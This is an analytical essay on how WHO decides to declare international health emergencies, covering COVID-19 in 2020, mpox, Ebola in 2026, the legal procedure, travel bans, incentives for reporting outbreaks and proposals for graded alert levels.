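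There is much less evidence that China lobbied against a declaration. Kang reports no request from Chinese officials that WHO withhold one. China could argue its case openly when its health ministry briefed the committee on 23 and 30 January, as the Regulations allow. The requests Kang does report concerned publicity. China wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other governments, and Galea told colleagues that WHO could not accept this. Chinese officials also asked WHO's team in Wuhan for help telling the public about the virus "without causing panic".

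The suspicion that China talked WHO out of a declaration is therefore unproven, but it is much clearer that China influenced the decision by withholding data. If WHO had received detailed patient records in early January, it could have assessed the spread between people well before the committee met. Instead, the committee had to decide within days of China's first public admission of such spread. Without that data, even members entirely independent of China could have been too cautious.

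The recordings suggest that WHO praised China in public to get more information from it. WHO cannot investigate an outbreak in a country without that country's cooperation. Ali Mokdad, a professor of global health at the University of Washington, thought China and WHO could have saved many lives by acting faster, but acknowledged that confronting China might have left WHO with no information. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor at the University of Sydney, said China could even have expelled WHO, but thought Tedros's continued defence of the Chinese government had damaged WHO's credibility.

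The benefits of praising China are hard to measure. WHO got a two-day visit to Wuhan in January and a longer mission in February, but it might have got both without calling China's transparency "very impressive". The genome came out because Zhang published it without permission, and WHO was still short of detailed patient data at the end of the month. Ryan told colleagues "We have to be consistent", pointing out that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania in September 2019 for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak.

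Praising China also did harm that WHO's defenders tend to overlook, because other governments were listening. On 23 January Tedros described the spread in China as "limited", although his staff had been complaining for weeks that they lacked the data to assess it. A health minister deciding whether to order masks could not have known that WHO's public confidence in China was partly diplomatic.

### What the Independent Panel concluded

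The Independent Panel found that the outbreak was "likely to have met the criteria" for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting on 22 January. The panel's members included Joanne Liu, the former MSF president who had pressed Chan to act on Ebola. The panel acknowledged that it was judging in hindsight and that officials had decided under great uncertainty.

Just before giving this view, the panel works through the notification test but not the stricter definition of a PHEIC. Its conclusion probably holds under that definition too, since the committee had already come close to accepting two of its three parts. Still, the panel's judgement that a declaration was possible on 22 January does not show that the members who disagreed had misread the treaty.

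More broadly, the panel criticized WHO for requiring too much evidence before warning countries about human-to-human transmission. WHO had followed its usual practice of basing advice on the balance of existing evidence. The panel argued that WHO should assume a new respiratory virus spreads between people unless evidence specifically indicates otherwise. It did not attribute the delay to WHO's leaders alone, because it described the Regulations as a "conservative instrument" that hinders rapid action.

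This change would have mattered more than moving the declaration by a week. In the first days of January, WHO could have advised countries to assume that the virus was contagious, without waiting for more data from China. A government could then no longer delay the warning by withholding evidence of transmission. But WHO would sometimes raise the alarm over a virus that hardly spreads.

In April 2020, Tedros defended WHO's timing, saying it had "sounded the alarm early", when there were just over 80 cases and no deaths outside China (UN News, 2020). The figures are right, but they show only how many cases countries had found by 30 January, so they are a poor measure of how far the virus had already spread.

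### February and the value of eight days

Declaring the emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January would have mattered only if governments had used the extra eight days, and most did little in the weeks after the declaration. On 4 February Tedros told governments of 176 cases in 24 countries outside China. By 11 March, when he called the outbreak a pandemic, there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries worldwide. The Independent Panel called February "a lost month" and found that many governments took serious action only in March, often after the virus was spreading widely at home or their hospitals had begun to fill.

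The panel thought governments had waited because they did not sufficiently appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the severity of the disease was uncertain. An earlier declaration would have done little about either problem. Some governments might have realized sooner that the threat was serious, but waiting would have looked even more reasonable with far fewer confirmed cases.

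Many of those who moved early did so without a declaration. Some places began screening travellers almost as soon as news from Wuhan became public, and a handful of countries put comprehensive measures in place before their first case. The panel credits the memory of SARS for much of the preparation in east and south-east Asia. An international vaccine fund began supporting its first candidates as early as 20 January. The United States, however, acted right after the declaration. On 31 January it declared a national public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days, a measure that went against the committee's advice on travel.

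A declaration on 22 January could still have helped. Governments would not have been told on 23 January that this was not yet a global emergency, a message that a minister who preferred to wait could easily quote. Some might also have ordered protective equipment sooner. By early February Tedros was warning of four- to six-month delays in supplies of masks and protective suits. Nobody can say how many governments would have ordered sooner, but the response to the actual declaration suggests that few would have.

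The earlier delays in China probably did more harm, because containment there did not depend on foreign governments believing an alarm. Retrospective Chinese data that Kang cites show the outbreak growing by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 January, when a state laboratory first decoded the genome, and 30 January. One study he mentions found that telling the public a week earlier to keep their distance, wear masks and avoid travel could have cut cases by up to two-thirds, and another estimated that intervening two weeks earlier could have cut them by 86%. Neither study estimates the effect of an earlier PHEIC, and a later section discusses the harm the eight days may have done.

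## Who makes the decision

At its first meeting on the new coronavirus, on 22 January 2020, the Emergency Committee's vote ended in a tie, the first known in such a committee according to Opinio Juris. Tedros could still have declared an emergency, because the committee only advises him, but he waited. Since then he has declared one emergency against the view of most committee members and another before any committee had met.

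### What Articles 12, 48 and 49 require

Article 12 of the International Health Regulations gives the Director-General the power to declare an emergency. Article 48 sets up the Emergency Committee, and Article 49 governs how it works. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) contains the current wording of all three.

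WHO staff act before any of these articles applies. They verify the event and carry out a rapid risk assessment before any decision to convene a committee, according to slides on the process (WHO, 2023). If staff do not refer an event upwards, the outside experts may never consider it. At this stage of the Ebola outbreak, in June 2014, officials advised Chan not to convene a committee.

If the Director-General concludes from an assessment that a PHEIC is occurring, he must consult the state where it is happening. The next step depends on the state's answer:

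- If the state agrees, he asks the committee for its views on temporary recommendations.
- If they reach no consensus within 48 hours, he has to use the Article 49 procedure, which means hearing the committee on whether the event is a PHEIC before he decides.

An unwilling government can slow a declaration but cannot block it. The committee can meet by telephone or video, and the government is not allowed to ask for a postponement to prepare its case.

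The Director-General clearly must hear the committee before declaring a PHEIC if the affected state disagrees that one exists. If the state agrees, the text is harder to interpret. Paragraph 2 of Article 12 then requires him to seek the committee's advice only on recommendations. But paragraph 4 lists the committee's advice among the things he "shall consider" in determining whether a PHEIC exists, with no exception for cases where the state agrees. Paragraph 2 also calls his first conclusion "preliminary", which could support a strict reading that he must hear the committee in both cases.

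Under the strict reading, every case would have to go to the committee before a declaration, so paragraph 3 would not need to send disputed cases there. It seems more natural to read paragraph 4 as requiring the Director-General to consider the committee's advice once he has it. WHO evidently took this view in May 2026, when Tedros cited paragraph 2 as the basis for his declaration.

The Director-General can declare an emergency without the committee if the affected state agrees, but he must hear the committee's views before he issues temporary recommendations. This is why WHO called its first instructions on Ebola in May 2026 "WHO advice". He must also consult the committee, under the Article 49 procedure, before he ends an emergency.

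The legal route used for the 2026 declaration was not new. The Regulations have had both procedures since 2005, and the 2024 amendments mainly added the question of whether a PHEIC is also a pandemic emergency. Chan could have used the faster route in 2014 if the affected states had agreed, though Guinea probably would not have. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog describes the 2026 declaration as an important step in putting the lessons of COVID-19 into practice, which may be true of the decision itself.

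The committee is less independent than the phrase "outside experts" suggests. The Director-General picks its members from a roster of experts, all of whom he appoints, including one at the request of each state. At least one member should be nominated by an affected state. The committee elects its own chair, but it gives its views only "at the request of the Director-General".

Opinio Juris makes much the same point as Mullen and colleagues, that Article 48 lets the committee consider only the legal criteria when advising whether a PHEIC exists. The Director-General must also consider international traffic. This would be a sensible division of labour, with scientists judging whether the event fits the definition and an official elected by governments answering for the consequences. But committees have not kept to it, as the 2019 Ebola meetings showed.

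### Mpox in 2022

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that causes fever and a painful rash. It had circulated for decades in central and west Africa. In May 2022 doctors in Europe and North America began finding it in people who had not travelled there, mostly men who had sex with men. The Emergency Committee met on 23 June, when WHO knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries, and advised against declaring an emergency.

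The committee met again on 21 July. By then there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five people had died. The members could not reach consensus. They took no formal vote, but Tedros told reporters that nine had been against a declaration and six in favour. He declared a PHEIC on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

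Members who opposed a declaration noted that most cases were in about a dozen countries and that few patients became severely ill. Some also feared that declaring an emergency would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men. Those in favour thought the event met all three parts of the definition and pointed to the growing number of countries with cases. Tedros gave weight to how quickly the virus had spread and how little anyone understood about the new ways it was spreading.

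Both sides could cite the later course of the outbreak. New cases peaked in August, and by the time the emergency ended in May 2023, WHO had counted about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. The disease was rarely fatal, as the majority had expected. But 87,000 cases of a disease that most of the affected countries had hardly ever seen is not an ordinary event, and the definition of a PHEIC does not require severity.

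The committee was closely divided over both the coronavirus in January 2020 and mpox in 2022. Tedros followed the members who wanted to wait in 2020, but in 2022 he declared an emergency despite similar objections. He therefore shares responsibility for the wait in 2020, although the tied vote that year made waiting easier to defend.

### Mpox in 2024

By August 2024 a new form of the mpox virus was spreading in eastern Congo and had reached Burundi, Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. Congo had reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths that year. On 14 August the committee unanimously advised Tedros to declare an emergency, and he did so the same day.

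The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, had declared its own emergency on 13 August. African heads of state made the agency autonomous in 2022, and its head can declare a public health emergency of continental security (PHECS) after consulting a group of experts. The mpox declaration was the first use of this power.

The main uses of a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security (PHECS) are to coordinate African governments, raise money and put the continent's priorities on record before WHO decides whether to declare an emergency. A PHECS has no effect under the International Health Regulations, so it does not require WHO to declare an emergency or issue temporary recommendations, and it creates no duties for countries outside Africa.

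On 7 August, six days before Africa CDC's declaration, Tedros announced that he would convene the committee, so the dates do not support the conclusion that Africa CDC forced WHO to act. The committee's members knew about the declaration when they met, but they had strong evidence of their own.

### Ebola in 2026

In his WHO statement of 17 May 2026, Tedros went through the three parts of the definition, much as Mullen and colleagues had wanted committees to do. He found the event extraordinary largely because the outbreak was probably much larger than the 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths on record. Eight of 13 early samples had tested positive, and a rate that high usually means that testing is missing many infections.

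As evidence of the risk to other states, he cited the two unconnected patients in Kampala. He thought an international response was needed partly to find out how far the virus had spread. The factors he listed did not include the Annex 2 checklist or advice from the committee, which did not yet exist.

At a briefing on 20 May, Tedros said he had consulted the health ministers of both countries and had acted because the need was urgent. He said he had made the declaration "early on Sunday", which was 17 May (WHO, 2026), though some WHO outbreak bulletins give 16 May. In the statement he thanked both governments for their frankness about the risk but did not say outright that they had agreed. The route he used implies that they had, since a disagreement would have sent the question to the committee.

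The committee met on 19 May 2026 and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, a professor at the University of Pretoria, told reporters that "our prime aim was to support the decision", according to Health Policy Watch. She added that the members also had to decide whether the outbreak was a PHEIC. But it would have been very hard for them to say no two days after Tedros had alerted the world. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the declaration was right than the committee's unanimous advice in 2024 was for the mpox declaration.

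Other evidence supports the declaration. Vinod Balasubramaniam, a virologist at Monash University in Malaysia, called it "scientifically justified" in Science Media Centre Spain's *The WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak*, a collection of expert reactions. By 21 May, WHO (2026) had counted 746 suspected cases in Congo and 85 confirmed cases in the two countries. Better searching must explain part of this rapid increase, but that also fits Tedros's view that the early counts were far too low.

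Tedros acted two days after laboratories confirmed the virus, but they had found it late. The timeline in WHO (2026), an outbreak bulletin, begins with a health worker who fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri, where four health workers died within four days. A team investigated on 13 May. A laboratory in the provincial capital, Bunia, tested 20 samples for Ebola, and all were negative because the standard test there detects only the more common Zaire species. Samples then had to go 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, where scientists confirmed the outbreak on 15 May.

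WHO called this a four-week gap in detection, though its own dates give about three weeks. The real gap was much longer. At a news conference in August, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, said that genetic sequencing showed the outbreak had begun in February. He said health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid (*WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

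Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved about two days, but the virus had already been spreading for about three months. Think Global Health compared the outbreak with five earlier ones and similarly concluded that detection had been late but the first response prompt. A better test in Bunia would probably have sped up the declaration more than any change in who makes it.

At its second meeting, in August, the committee praised Uganda, which had detected no new cases since 16 July, but called the epidemic's growth in Congo a matter of "grave concern", according to WHO. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) noted that the epidemic was by then the second-deadliest Ebola outbreak on record.

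The Ebola response had produced mixed results by November, according to a joint statement by United Nations agencies and Africa CDC, allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Health teams had brought most of the early centres under control, including Mongbwalu, and new cases in Bunia had halved. But Congo was still reporting 400 to 500 new cases a week, and the virus had reached 67 health zones in eight provinces. Travellers had carried it to Kenya and Nigeria. Two-thirds of confirmed deaths were happening in the community, a sign that responders were still finding infections too late.

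### Publishing votes and names

Emergency Committees meet in private. The public learned of the nine-to-six split over mpox because Tedros mentioned it to reporters. For the Ebola meeting of May 2026, WHO reported only that the committee's advice "aligned" with his determination.

The 2024 amendments require the Director-General to tell all states who sat on the committee, what its views were and what evidence supported the recommendations, and then to publish this information. WHO can no longer keep members' names secret for over a year, as it did during the 2009 influenza pandemic. But the amended Regulations don't require it to publish how many members held each view.

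The same treaty has a more open model in the Review Committee, which advises on amendments and on how the Regulations are working.

| | Emergency Committee | Review Committee |
|---|---|---|
| How members decide | No voting rule | Majority of members present and voting |
| Who else can attend | Affected states present their views | WHO invites member states, UN bodies and some non-governmental organisations |
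| Members who disagree | No specific provision | May write a dissent, which becomes part of the report |
| Written result | A brief summary | A full report that nobody may change without the committee's consent |

WHO's general rules for expert committees, which the amendments also apply to the Emergency Committee, may fill some of these gaps.

The main argument for publishing vote counts is that governments need to know how close a decision was. When WHO said in January 2020 that the coronavirus was not yet an international emergency, a health minister might have prepared differently if they had known the vote was tied. WHO did disclose that members had "divergent views", but a tie is a stronger warning. Publishing written dissents would also let outsiders check whether members had applied the legal criteria.

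Publishing how each person voted is riskier. Many members work for governments or public institutions, and an expert from a country with close ties to the affected state could face pressure before the meeting or punishment afterwards. A published majority against a declaration could also give governments an excuse to ignore it. WHO could largely avoid the first risk by publishing the count and the reasons without names. The second risk would remain, but news of the 2022 split came out immediately anyway. On balance, anonymous counts and dissents seem worth publishing.

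### Taking the decision away from the Director-General

The Harvard and London panel's idea of letting a politically protected committee make declarations is appealing. A Director-General depends on governments for money, access to outbreaks and, in a first term, re-election, while independent experts would have less to lose by offending them.

The record only partly supports this proposal. If the committees' advice had been final, the 2018–2019 Ebola epidemic would not have become an emergency any sooner, because Tedros followed the committee each time. The tie of January 2020 would have produced no declaration, and mpox would not have become an emergency in July 2022. The one time Tedros openly disagreed with a committee, he was the one who favored declaring an emergency. A committee with real power might behave differently, since its members could no longer leave the responsibility to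 someone else.

The 2014 Ebola outbreak is the strongest argument for the reform, but the problem then was that nobody consulted the committee. A smaller change would address that. The committee, or a certain number of experts on the roster, could have the right to call a meeting without waiting for the Director-General, who would still make the decision.

The Independent Panel preferred to protect the Director-General, and in 2021 it recommended a single seven-year term instead of the current five years with one possible re-election. Tedros's record fits the idea that the prospect of re-election holds a Director-General back. He waited to declare the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, during his first term. He overruled the mpox committee two months after winning his second and last term, and he declared the Ebola emergency near the end of that term. But these are only three decisions by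 one man, who had been through COVID-19 by the time of the last two, so they do not show that this was why he waited.

### Regional declarers

Africa CDC shows that a second body can raise an alarm without a change to the Regulations. In 2022 the United States proposed going further by letting WHO's regional directors declare emergencies of regional concern. The 2024 amendments did not include this, and Article 12 still gives the power to the Director-General alone.

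A regional body can act over a danger that matters greatly to its members but little to the rest of the world, and it may hear about an outbreak sooner. Critics usually object that it would be too close to governments that want to avoid bad news. The emails from 2014 are a reason to doubt this, since WHO's senior staff in Africa proposed a declaration and headquarters resisted. But a continental agency answers to the governments whose trade would suffer, and Africa CDC has used its power too rarely for anyone to judge how it handles that pressure.

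Having two bodies that can declare an emergency also makes it less likely that one cautious leader will hold up an alarm. Africa CDC declared an emergency over mpox in 2024 before WHO did, and in 2026 WHO declared first while Africa CDC was still consulting its experts, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. The protection is limited because both bodies rely on much the same laboratories and government reports. Neither could have declared an emergency in March 2026 over a virus that nobody had identified. Two bodies can also contradict each other or raise more false alarms, although neither problem occurred over mpox in 2024.

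### The departure of the United States

The United States left WHO in January 2026. Its departure did not reduce the Director-General's legal power, because he does not need the consent of countries where the event is not occurring. Four months later, he declared the Ebola emergency by the ordinary procedure.

The position is less certain if an outbreak begins in the United States. A state can be a party to the Regulations without being a member of WHO, as Liechtenstein and the Holy See are, so leaving WHO did not obviously end American obligations under the treaty. The US government had also rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, so at most the older text binds it. If it no longer considers itself a party, WHO cannot count on receiving a report within 24 hours or an answer to its questions. WHO could still learn of the outbreak from doctors, journalists or other countries, and the Director-General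 could declare an emergency on that evidence, though he would probably have less of it and receive it later.

Funding is a more immediate concern, because the United States had usually been WHO's largest donor. In May 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own surveillance and does not replace it. Reporters asked him repeatedly whether American cuts to surveillance programmes in Congo had contributed to the delay. Health Policy Watch reports that he declined to link the two directly, since the known problem was that laboratories had used the wrong test. Even if the cuts did not cause this failure, they could still weaken detection in future.

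The United States' withdrawal from WHO has probably had the least effect on how closely the country follows WHO's advice. It barred citizens of Congo and Uganda from entering in 2026, although WHO had advised against travel restrictions. But it had also gone against the committee's travel advice in January 2020, when it was still a member.

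## What a declaration sets off, and whether it should have levels

Legally, a PHEIC places more duties on WHO than on governments, which mostly receive temporary recommendations. Some states proposed amendments that would have changed the nature of these recommendations, but WHO's Review Committee argued against them because it thought recommendations might work better in an emergency if they were not mandatory (PAHO, 2023).

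The amendments that states did adopt in 2024 gave WHO new duties over vaccines, medicines, tests and protective equipment. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changed passages. During any PHEIC, the Director-General must assess which products countries need and whether they can get and afford them, and publish the results. He must also use existing arrangements for distributing them or help states set up new ones. When a government asks WHO for a manufacturer's technical file to speed up its approval of a product, WHO must provide it within 30 days if the manufacturer agrees.

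States promise to encourage companies in their territory to widen access and to disclose relevant terms of their research contracts, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), from the South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, concludes that WHO has limited authority to act on these aims. That seems right, since WHO still cannot order a company to sell a vaccine or a government to give one away.

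The Regulations attach no money to a declaration. The amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, but it mainly seeks funds for countries' permanent ability to detect and handle outbreaks, and contributions are voluntary. Wenham, Kavanagh and colleagues explain in *Problematic Traffic Light Approaches to Public Health Emergencies of International Concern (PHEICs)* (*Lancet*, 2021) that in some countries a PHEIC can automatically release national funds or put emergency plans into effect.

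They also point out that nobody has comprehensive data on how declarations change what governments do. Even for Ebola, the effect on aid is hard to isolate, because in 2014 deaths rose along with aid, and in eastern Congo much of the aid came before the declaration. Researchers know far more about travel restrictions, which they can count and date.

### Travel restrictions in 2014 and 2020

When WHO declared the West African Ebola emergency in August 2014, it advised against general bans on travel. In *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, Rhymer and Speare (2016) checked how many states followed this advice. In March and April 2015 they searched government, travel and news websites, and wrote to embassies when a country's rules were unclear. They got usable information on 187 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations.

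Of these, 58 had gone further than WHO advised. Forty-three refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. Eight required a medical certificate, six imposed quarantine, and Kazakhstan excluded citizens of the affected countries but admitted other foreigners who had worked there. Entry bans were common in the Americas (15 of 35 countries) and Africa (18 of 44), but in WHO's European region only Romania had one.

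Some of these rules made little medical sense. Afghanistan required a doctor's certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, but an infected person can go 21 days without symptoms and may still test negative in the first days of illness. However, a country that exceeds WHO's advice does not automatically breach the treaty, because Article 43 allows stricter measures that have a scientific basis. The survey recorded only the rules in force seven months after the declaration, so it cannot show whether the declaration led to them.

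In *Provoking Barriers* (2017), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop used newspapers and government documents to date each state's first restriction. She found 44 states that imposed one, and only two did so before the declaration, Gambia in April and Bahrain four days ahead of it. The others acted from 9 August onward, the day after Chan's announcement, and almost half of the 44 imposed their first restriction within about two weeks of it.

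Worsnop then compared those two weeks with the rest of the period from March 2014 to January 2015. With the number of Ebola cases held constant, about 1.3 more states a day imposed restrictions in those weeks than at other times. Neither cases nor deaths predicted when states would act. Media coverage did, but more states still imposed restrictions in those two weeks after she accounted for it.

The declaration and the wave of travel bans could also have had a common cause. Rich countries might have become frightened in early August, pressed WHO to act and closed their own borders. Worsnop tested this and found that richer states were no more likely than others to impose restrictions in the two weeks, while African states were more likely to. Her list of other events that might explain the timing includes the American and Spanish patients but leaves out the air passenger who took Ebola to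 Nigeria in late July. That case must have worried African governments in particular, and it may account for some of the effect. But it would not easily explain why restrictions started the day after the declaration and not a week earlier.

Governments have political reasons to ignore WHO's advice. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers. *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2016) argues that leaders used the barriers as political cover. If the virus arrives anyway, a minister can say the government tried to keep it out. A declaration probably makes it riskier for that minister to be seen doing nothing.

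*Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that decisions by states only partly explain the interruption of travel during the West African epidemic, because businesses and other organisations also made their own decisions. The affected countries would have lost some flights even if every government had followed WHO's advice.

Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, found that by the end of March 2020 every state bound by the Regulations had imposed a border restriction that WHO had recommended against. Most had started with travel warnings and screening, which WHO accepted. New restrictions were most frequent in the days after 30 January, when Tedros declared the PHEIC, and after 11 March, when he called COVID-19 a pandemic. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the spread of the virus, media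 coverage and other events. Argentina, Japan, the United States and several other countries cited one of the two announcements as a reason for their restrictions.

| Outbreak | Study | States with restrictions | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | Worsnop | 47 | Trade or travel barriers |
| Ebola, 2014–2015 | Worsnop | 44 of 194 | Bans, flight cancellations, visa and certificate rules; not quarantine alone |
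| Ebola, spring 2015 | Rhymer and Speare | 58 of 187 | Entry bans, certificates and quarantine still in force |
| COVID-19, to March 2020 | Worsnop and colleagues | All | Quarantine, entry restrictions, flight suspensions and border closures |

Ebola is better evidence than COVID-19 that a declaration itself provokes restrictions. In 2014 the epidemic was already months old when WHO declared the emergency, so the declaration is fairly easy to separate from the outbreak. In January 2020 the committee advised a declaration partly because the virus had begun to spread outside China, which was itself a reason to close borders.

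It is also less clear that governments were wrong in 2020. A committee that reviewed how the Regulations worked during COVID-19 concluded that WHO's early advice on containment should have included quarantine, and that travel restrictions are more effective when they come early (Ravelo, 2021, *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*). If the committee was right, some of what the studies count as disregard for WHO's advice was good policy.

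### Why a state might report late

A country affected by a travel ban loses visitors and trade, whether or not the ban slows the virus. *Pacing Forward in the Face of Fragility* cites an estimate that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lost US$2.2 billion of economic output in 2015, though the epidemic would have caused much of that loss even with every border open.

Worsnop describes this as a problem of promises that governments cannot be trusted to keep. All states benefit if outbreaks are reported early, and countries are more likely to report early if nobody punishes them for it. But when an outbreak occurs, some governments come under pressure at home to close the border, and they face almost no penalty for breaking their promise. A country that finds a new disease knows this and has a reason to keep quiet.

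Governments feared the consequences of reporting outbreaks long before the PHEIC existed. The 1951 rules required them to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. Many did not, and *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* notes that they justified this by pointing to what had happened to countries that did. During a cholera outbreak in Iran, Iraq, Afghanistan and Uzbekistan in 1965, 33 countries imposed excessive restrictions, and some banned food imports.

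A government may report an outbreak late because it hid the outbreak or because it did not know about it. Most policy deals with the second problem by paying for laboratories and better surveillance. In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop compared the two explanations using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found that both unwillingness and inability to report caused delays. She had to infer governments' motives, because no dataset records them directly, but her finding fits Guinea's decision in 2014 to leave suspected cases out of its reports to WHO.

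*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* offers a more direct test, because the incentives changed twice. It examines reports of meningococcal meningitis, a dangerous infection of the lining of the brain, from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. In 1987 many countries reported a large outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, and from 1988 pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements. Fewer countries then reported meningitis, and the drop was clearest among those with relatively few cases in the past. In 1996, after another large outbreak, a new international scheme began supplying vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks. Reporting then rose among countries that had not reported any before.

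Other explanations could account for part of this. Vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some cases, and the 1996 outbreak may have made doctors more alert. But reporting fell when it had worse consequences for the country and rose when it brought vaccines, as one would expect if governments were weighing those consequences. The researchers think that in the long term these incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting than help with surveillance.

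WHO could try to deter unjustified bans. Since 2007, the Regulations have let it name states that impose excessive measures, but it did not do so over H1N1 or Ebola. WHO counted 47 states with excessive restrictions during the Ebola epidemic, and an official told Worsnop that it did not plan to publish the list. She considers this understandable, since WHO depends on the same governments for money and cooperation. The 2024 amendments let the Director-General help two states discuss a disputed measure. The states must keep what they share confidential unless they agree otherwise, which makes public pressure less likely.

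Worsnop's other suggestion is to persuade the public that bans do little to stop a disease, so that politicians gain less from imposing them. This was a reasonable plan in 2017, but it would be much harder to carry out now that nearly everyone has lived under some kind of border restriction during COVID-19.

The meningitis study suggests a third approach, which is to make countries benefit more from reporting outbreaks. The new duties on health products could help if a country that reports an outbreak can expect to receive vaccines and tests. But the duties are so weak that a health minister would be taking a considerable risk by counting on them.

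### The case for a level below the PHEIC

Because restrictions follow a declaration, officials have a reason to postpone it, and the Regulations gave them no lower level of alert to use in the meantime. After the West African epidemic, one recommendation was to add an intermediate level that would alert the wider world earlier. Tedros, the Emergency Committee, the United States, France and Germany supported the idea when it came up again in 2020. Pavone (2022) notes that the various proposals all aimed to encourage earlier reporting and response.

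Many of the proposals resembled a traffic light, with an amber level before the red of a PHEIC. The committee that reviewed the Regulations in 2021 said such a level could help countries match their preparations to the risk and help WHO raise money sooner. It added that affected governments might be more open if an alert did not bring the travel restrictions they associate with a PHEIC.

January 2020 is the best example for those who want levels. The Emergency Committee was divided, but it might well have agreed on a warning if there had been an amber level. Governments would then have heard on 23 January that the danger was rising, rather than that there was not yet a global emergency.

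### The objections

Wenham and colleagues believe that extra levels would mostly reproduce the existing problems. WHO would need indicators to separate amber from red, but it rarely has good data in the first weeks of an outbreak. Governments would still press it not to move to red, perhaps harder than before, because amber would be an alternative everyone could accept. An outbreak could then stay at amber for months while other countries got used to it.

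They support this with experience from other fields. The United States had a five-level, colour-coded scale for terrorist threats. It spent its last five years at yellow and never went down to green, and the government abandoned it because the alerts gave people too little information to act on. The United Nations has three levels for humanitarian crises, but the second and third have the same criteria, and only the third has been shown to bring a faster response. The lower phases of the international scale for food shortages did not prompt enough action before the Somali famine of 2011.

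These cases show that a graded alarm can fail, but the authors chose the three examples, and each had particular faults. A local police chief learns very little from a nationwide terrorism alert. An amber alert about a named disease in a named city could come with specific advice, such as testing travellers with pneumonia.

Wenham and colleagues' worry about data is also less serious than it looks, because WHO already has to judge whether an event is "extraordinary" without numerical indicators and could judge an intermediate level the same way. Their point about political pressure is stronger. The officials who advised Chan against a declaration in June 2014 could just as easily have recommended amber and kept the alert at that level until August. But an amber alert in June would still have been more than WHO issued.

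Worsnop doubts that an intermediate level would prevent travel bans. Any official warning about a serious outbreak might provoke some bans, and others could follow when WHO eventually declared a PHEIC. MERS is some evidence that a warning alone may not provoke bans. The Emergency Committee publicly warned of further outbreaks, yet Worsnop mentions the lack of travel and trade barriers against the affected countries. MERS rarely spread outside hospitals, though, so governments may have been less afraid of it.

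Wenham and colleagues also reject separate regional alarms. They fear that countries outside the region would wrongly feel safe and be slower to send money and supplies the region lacked. The 2024 mpox emergency does not support this fear, since WHO declared a PHEIC one day after Africa CDC's regional declaration. But a single case with such a short interval is a weak test.

The 2021 review committee opposed an intermediate level, mainly because it would not make governments follow WHO's advice. The committee wanted WHO to publish its rapid risk assessments more assertively, perhaps in a new "World Alert and Response Notice" (WARN) that would tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis. Ravelo also reports that the committee wanted a new acronym for PHEIC, because people pronounce it "fake".

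A WARN notice would be much like an amber alert, except that it would have no legal definition and need no committee vote. That could be an advantage, because WHO staff could issue one quickly and nobody would have to agree on what amber means. But governments would find it easier to overlook.

A lower level would probably help when experts are unsure how dangerous an outbreak is, as in January 2020. It would help much less when they agree about the danger but fear the reaction to a declaration. In June 2019, an amber alert would have understated the danger as the members of the Ebola committee saw it.

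### The pandemic emergency

In 2024 governments added a level above the PHEIC. Under the amended Article 1, a pandemic emergency is a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused and that meets four further conditions:

- **Spread:** the disease has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- **Health systems:** it is exceeding those states' capacity to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
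- **Disruption:** it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Disruption to international traffic and trade counts.
- **Response:** it requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold. A chemical or radioactive release can be a PHEIC but never a pandemic emergency. The definition contains no numbers, and a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full.

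The second condition concerns the strain on health systems, which influenza phase 6 ignored in 2009. When Chan declared that pandemic, the virus had clearly spread widely, but most hospitals were coping, so it would have been hard to show that health systems were being overwhelmed. Earlier, in late April, when alarming reports were coming from Mexico, she could have argued that there was a high risk of it. WHO would therefore still have had to guess early about severity under the new definition.

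If governments respond to a PHEIC by closing their borders, the disruption to traffic and trade helps to meet the third condition for a pandemic emergency, the higher level of alarm. Oddly, travel bans that WHO had advised against could therefore count as evidence for declaring one.

The Director-General decides whether an event is a PHEIC. If it is, he must then decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency, considering the same factors. The Emergency Committee can advise him on both decisions.

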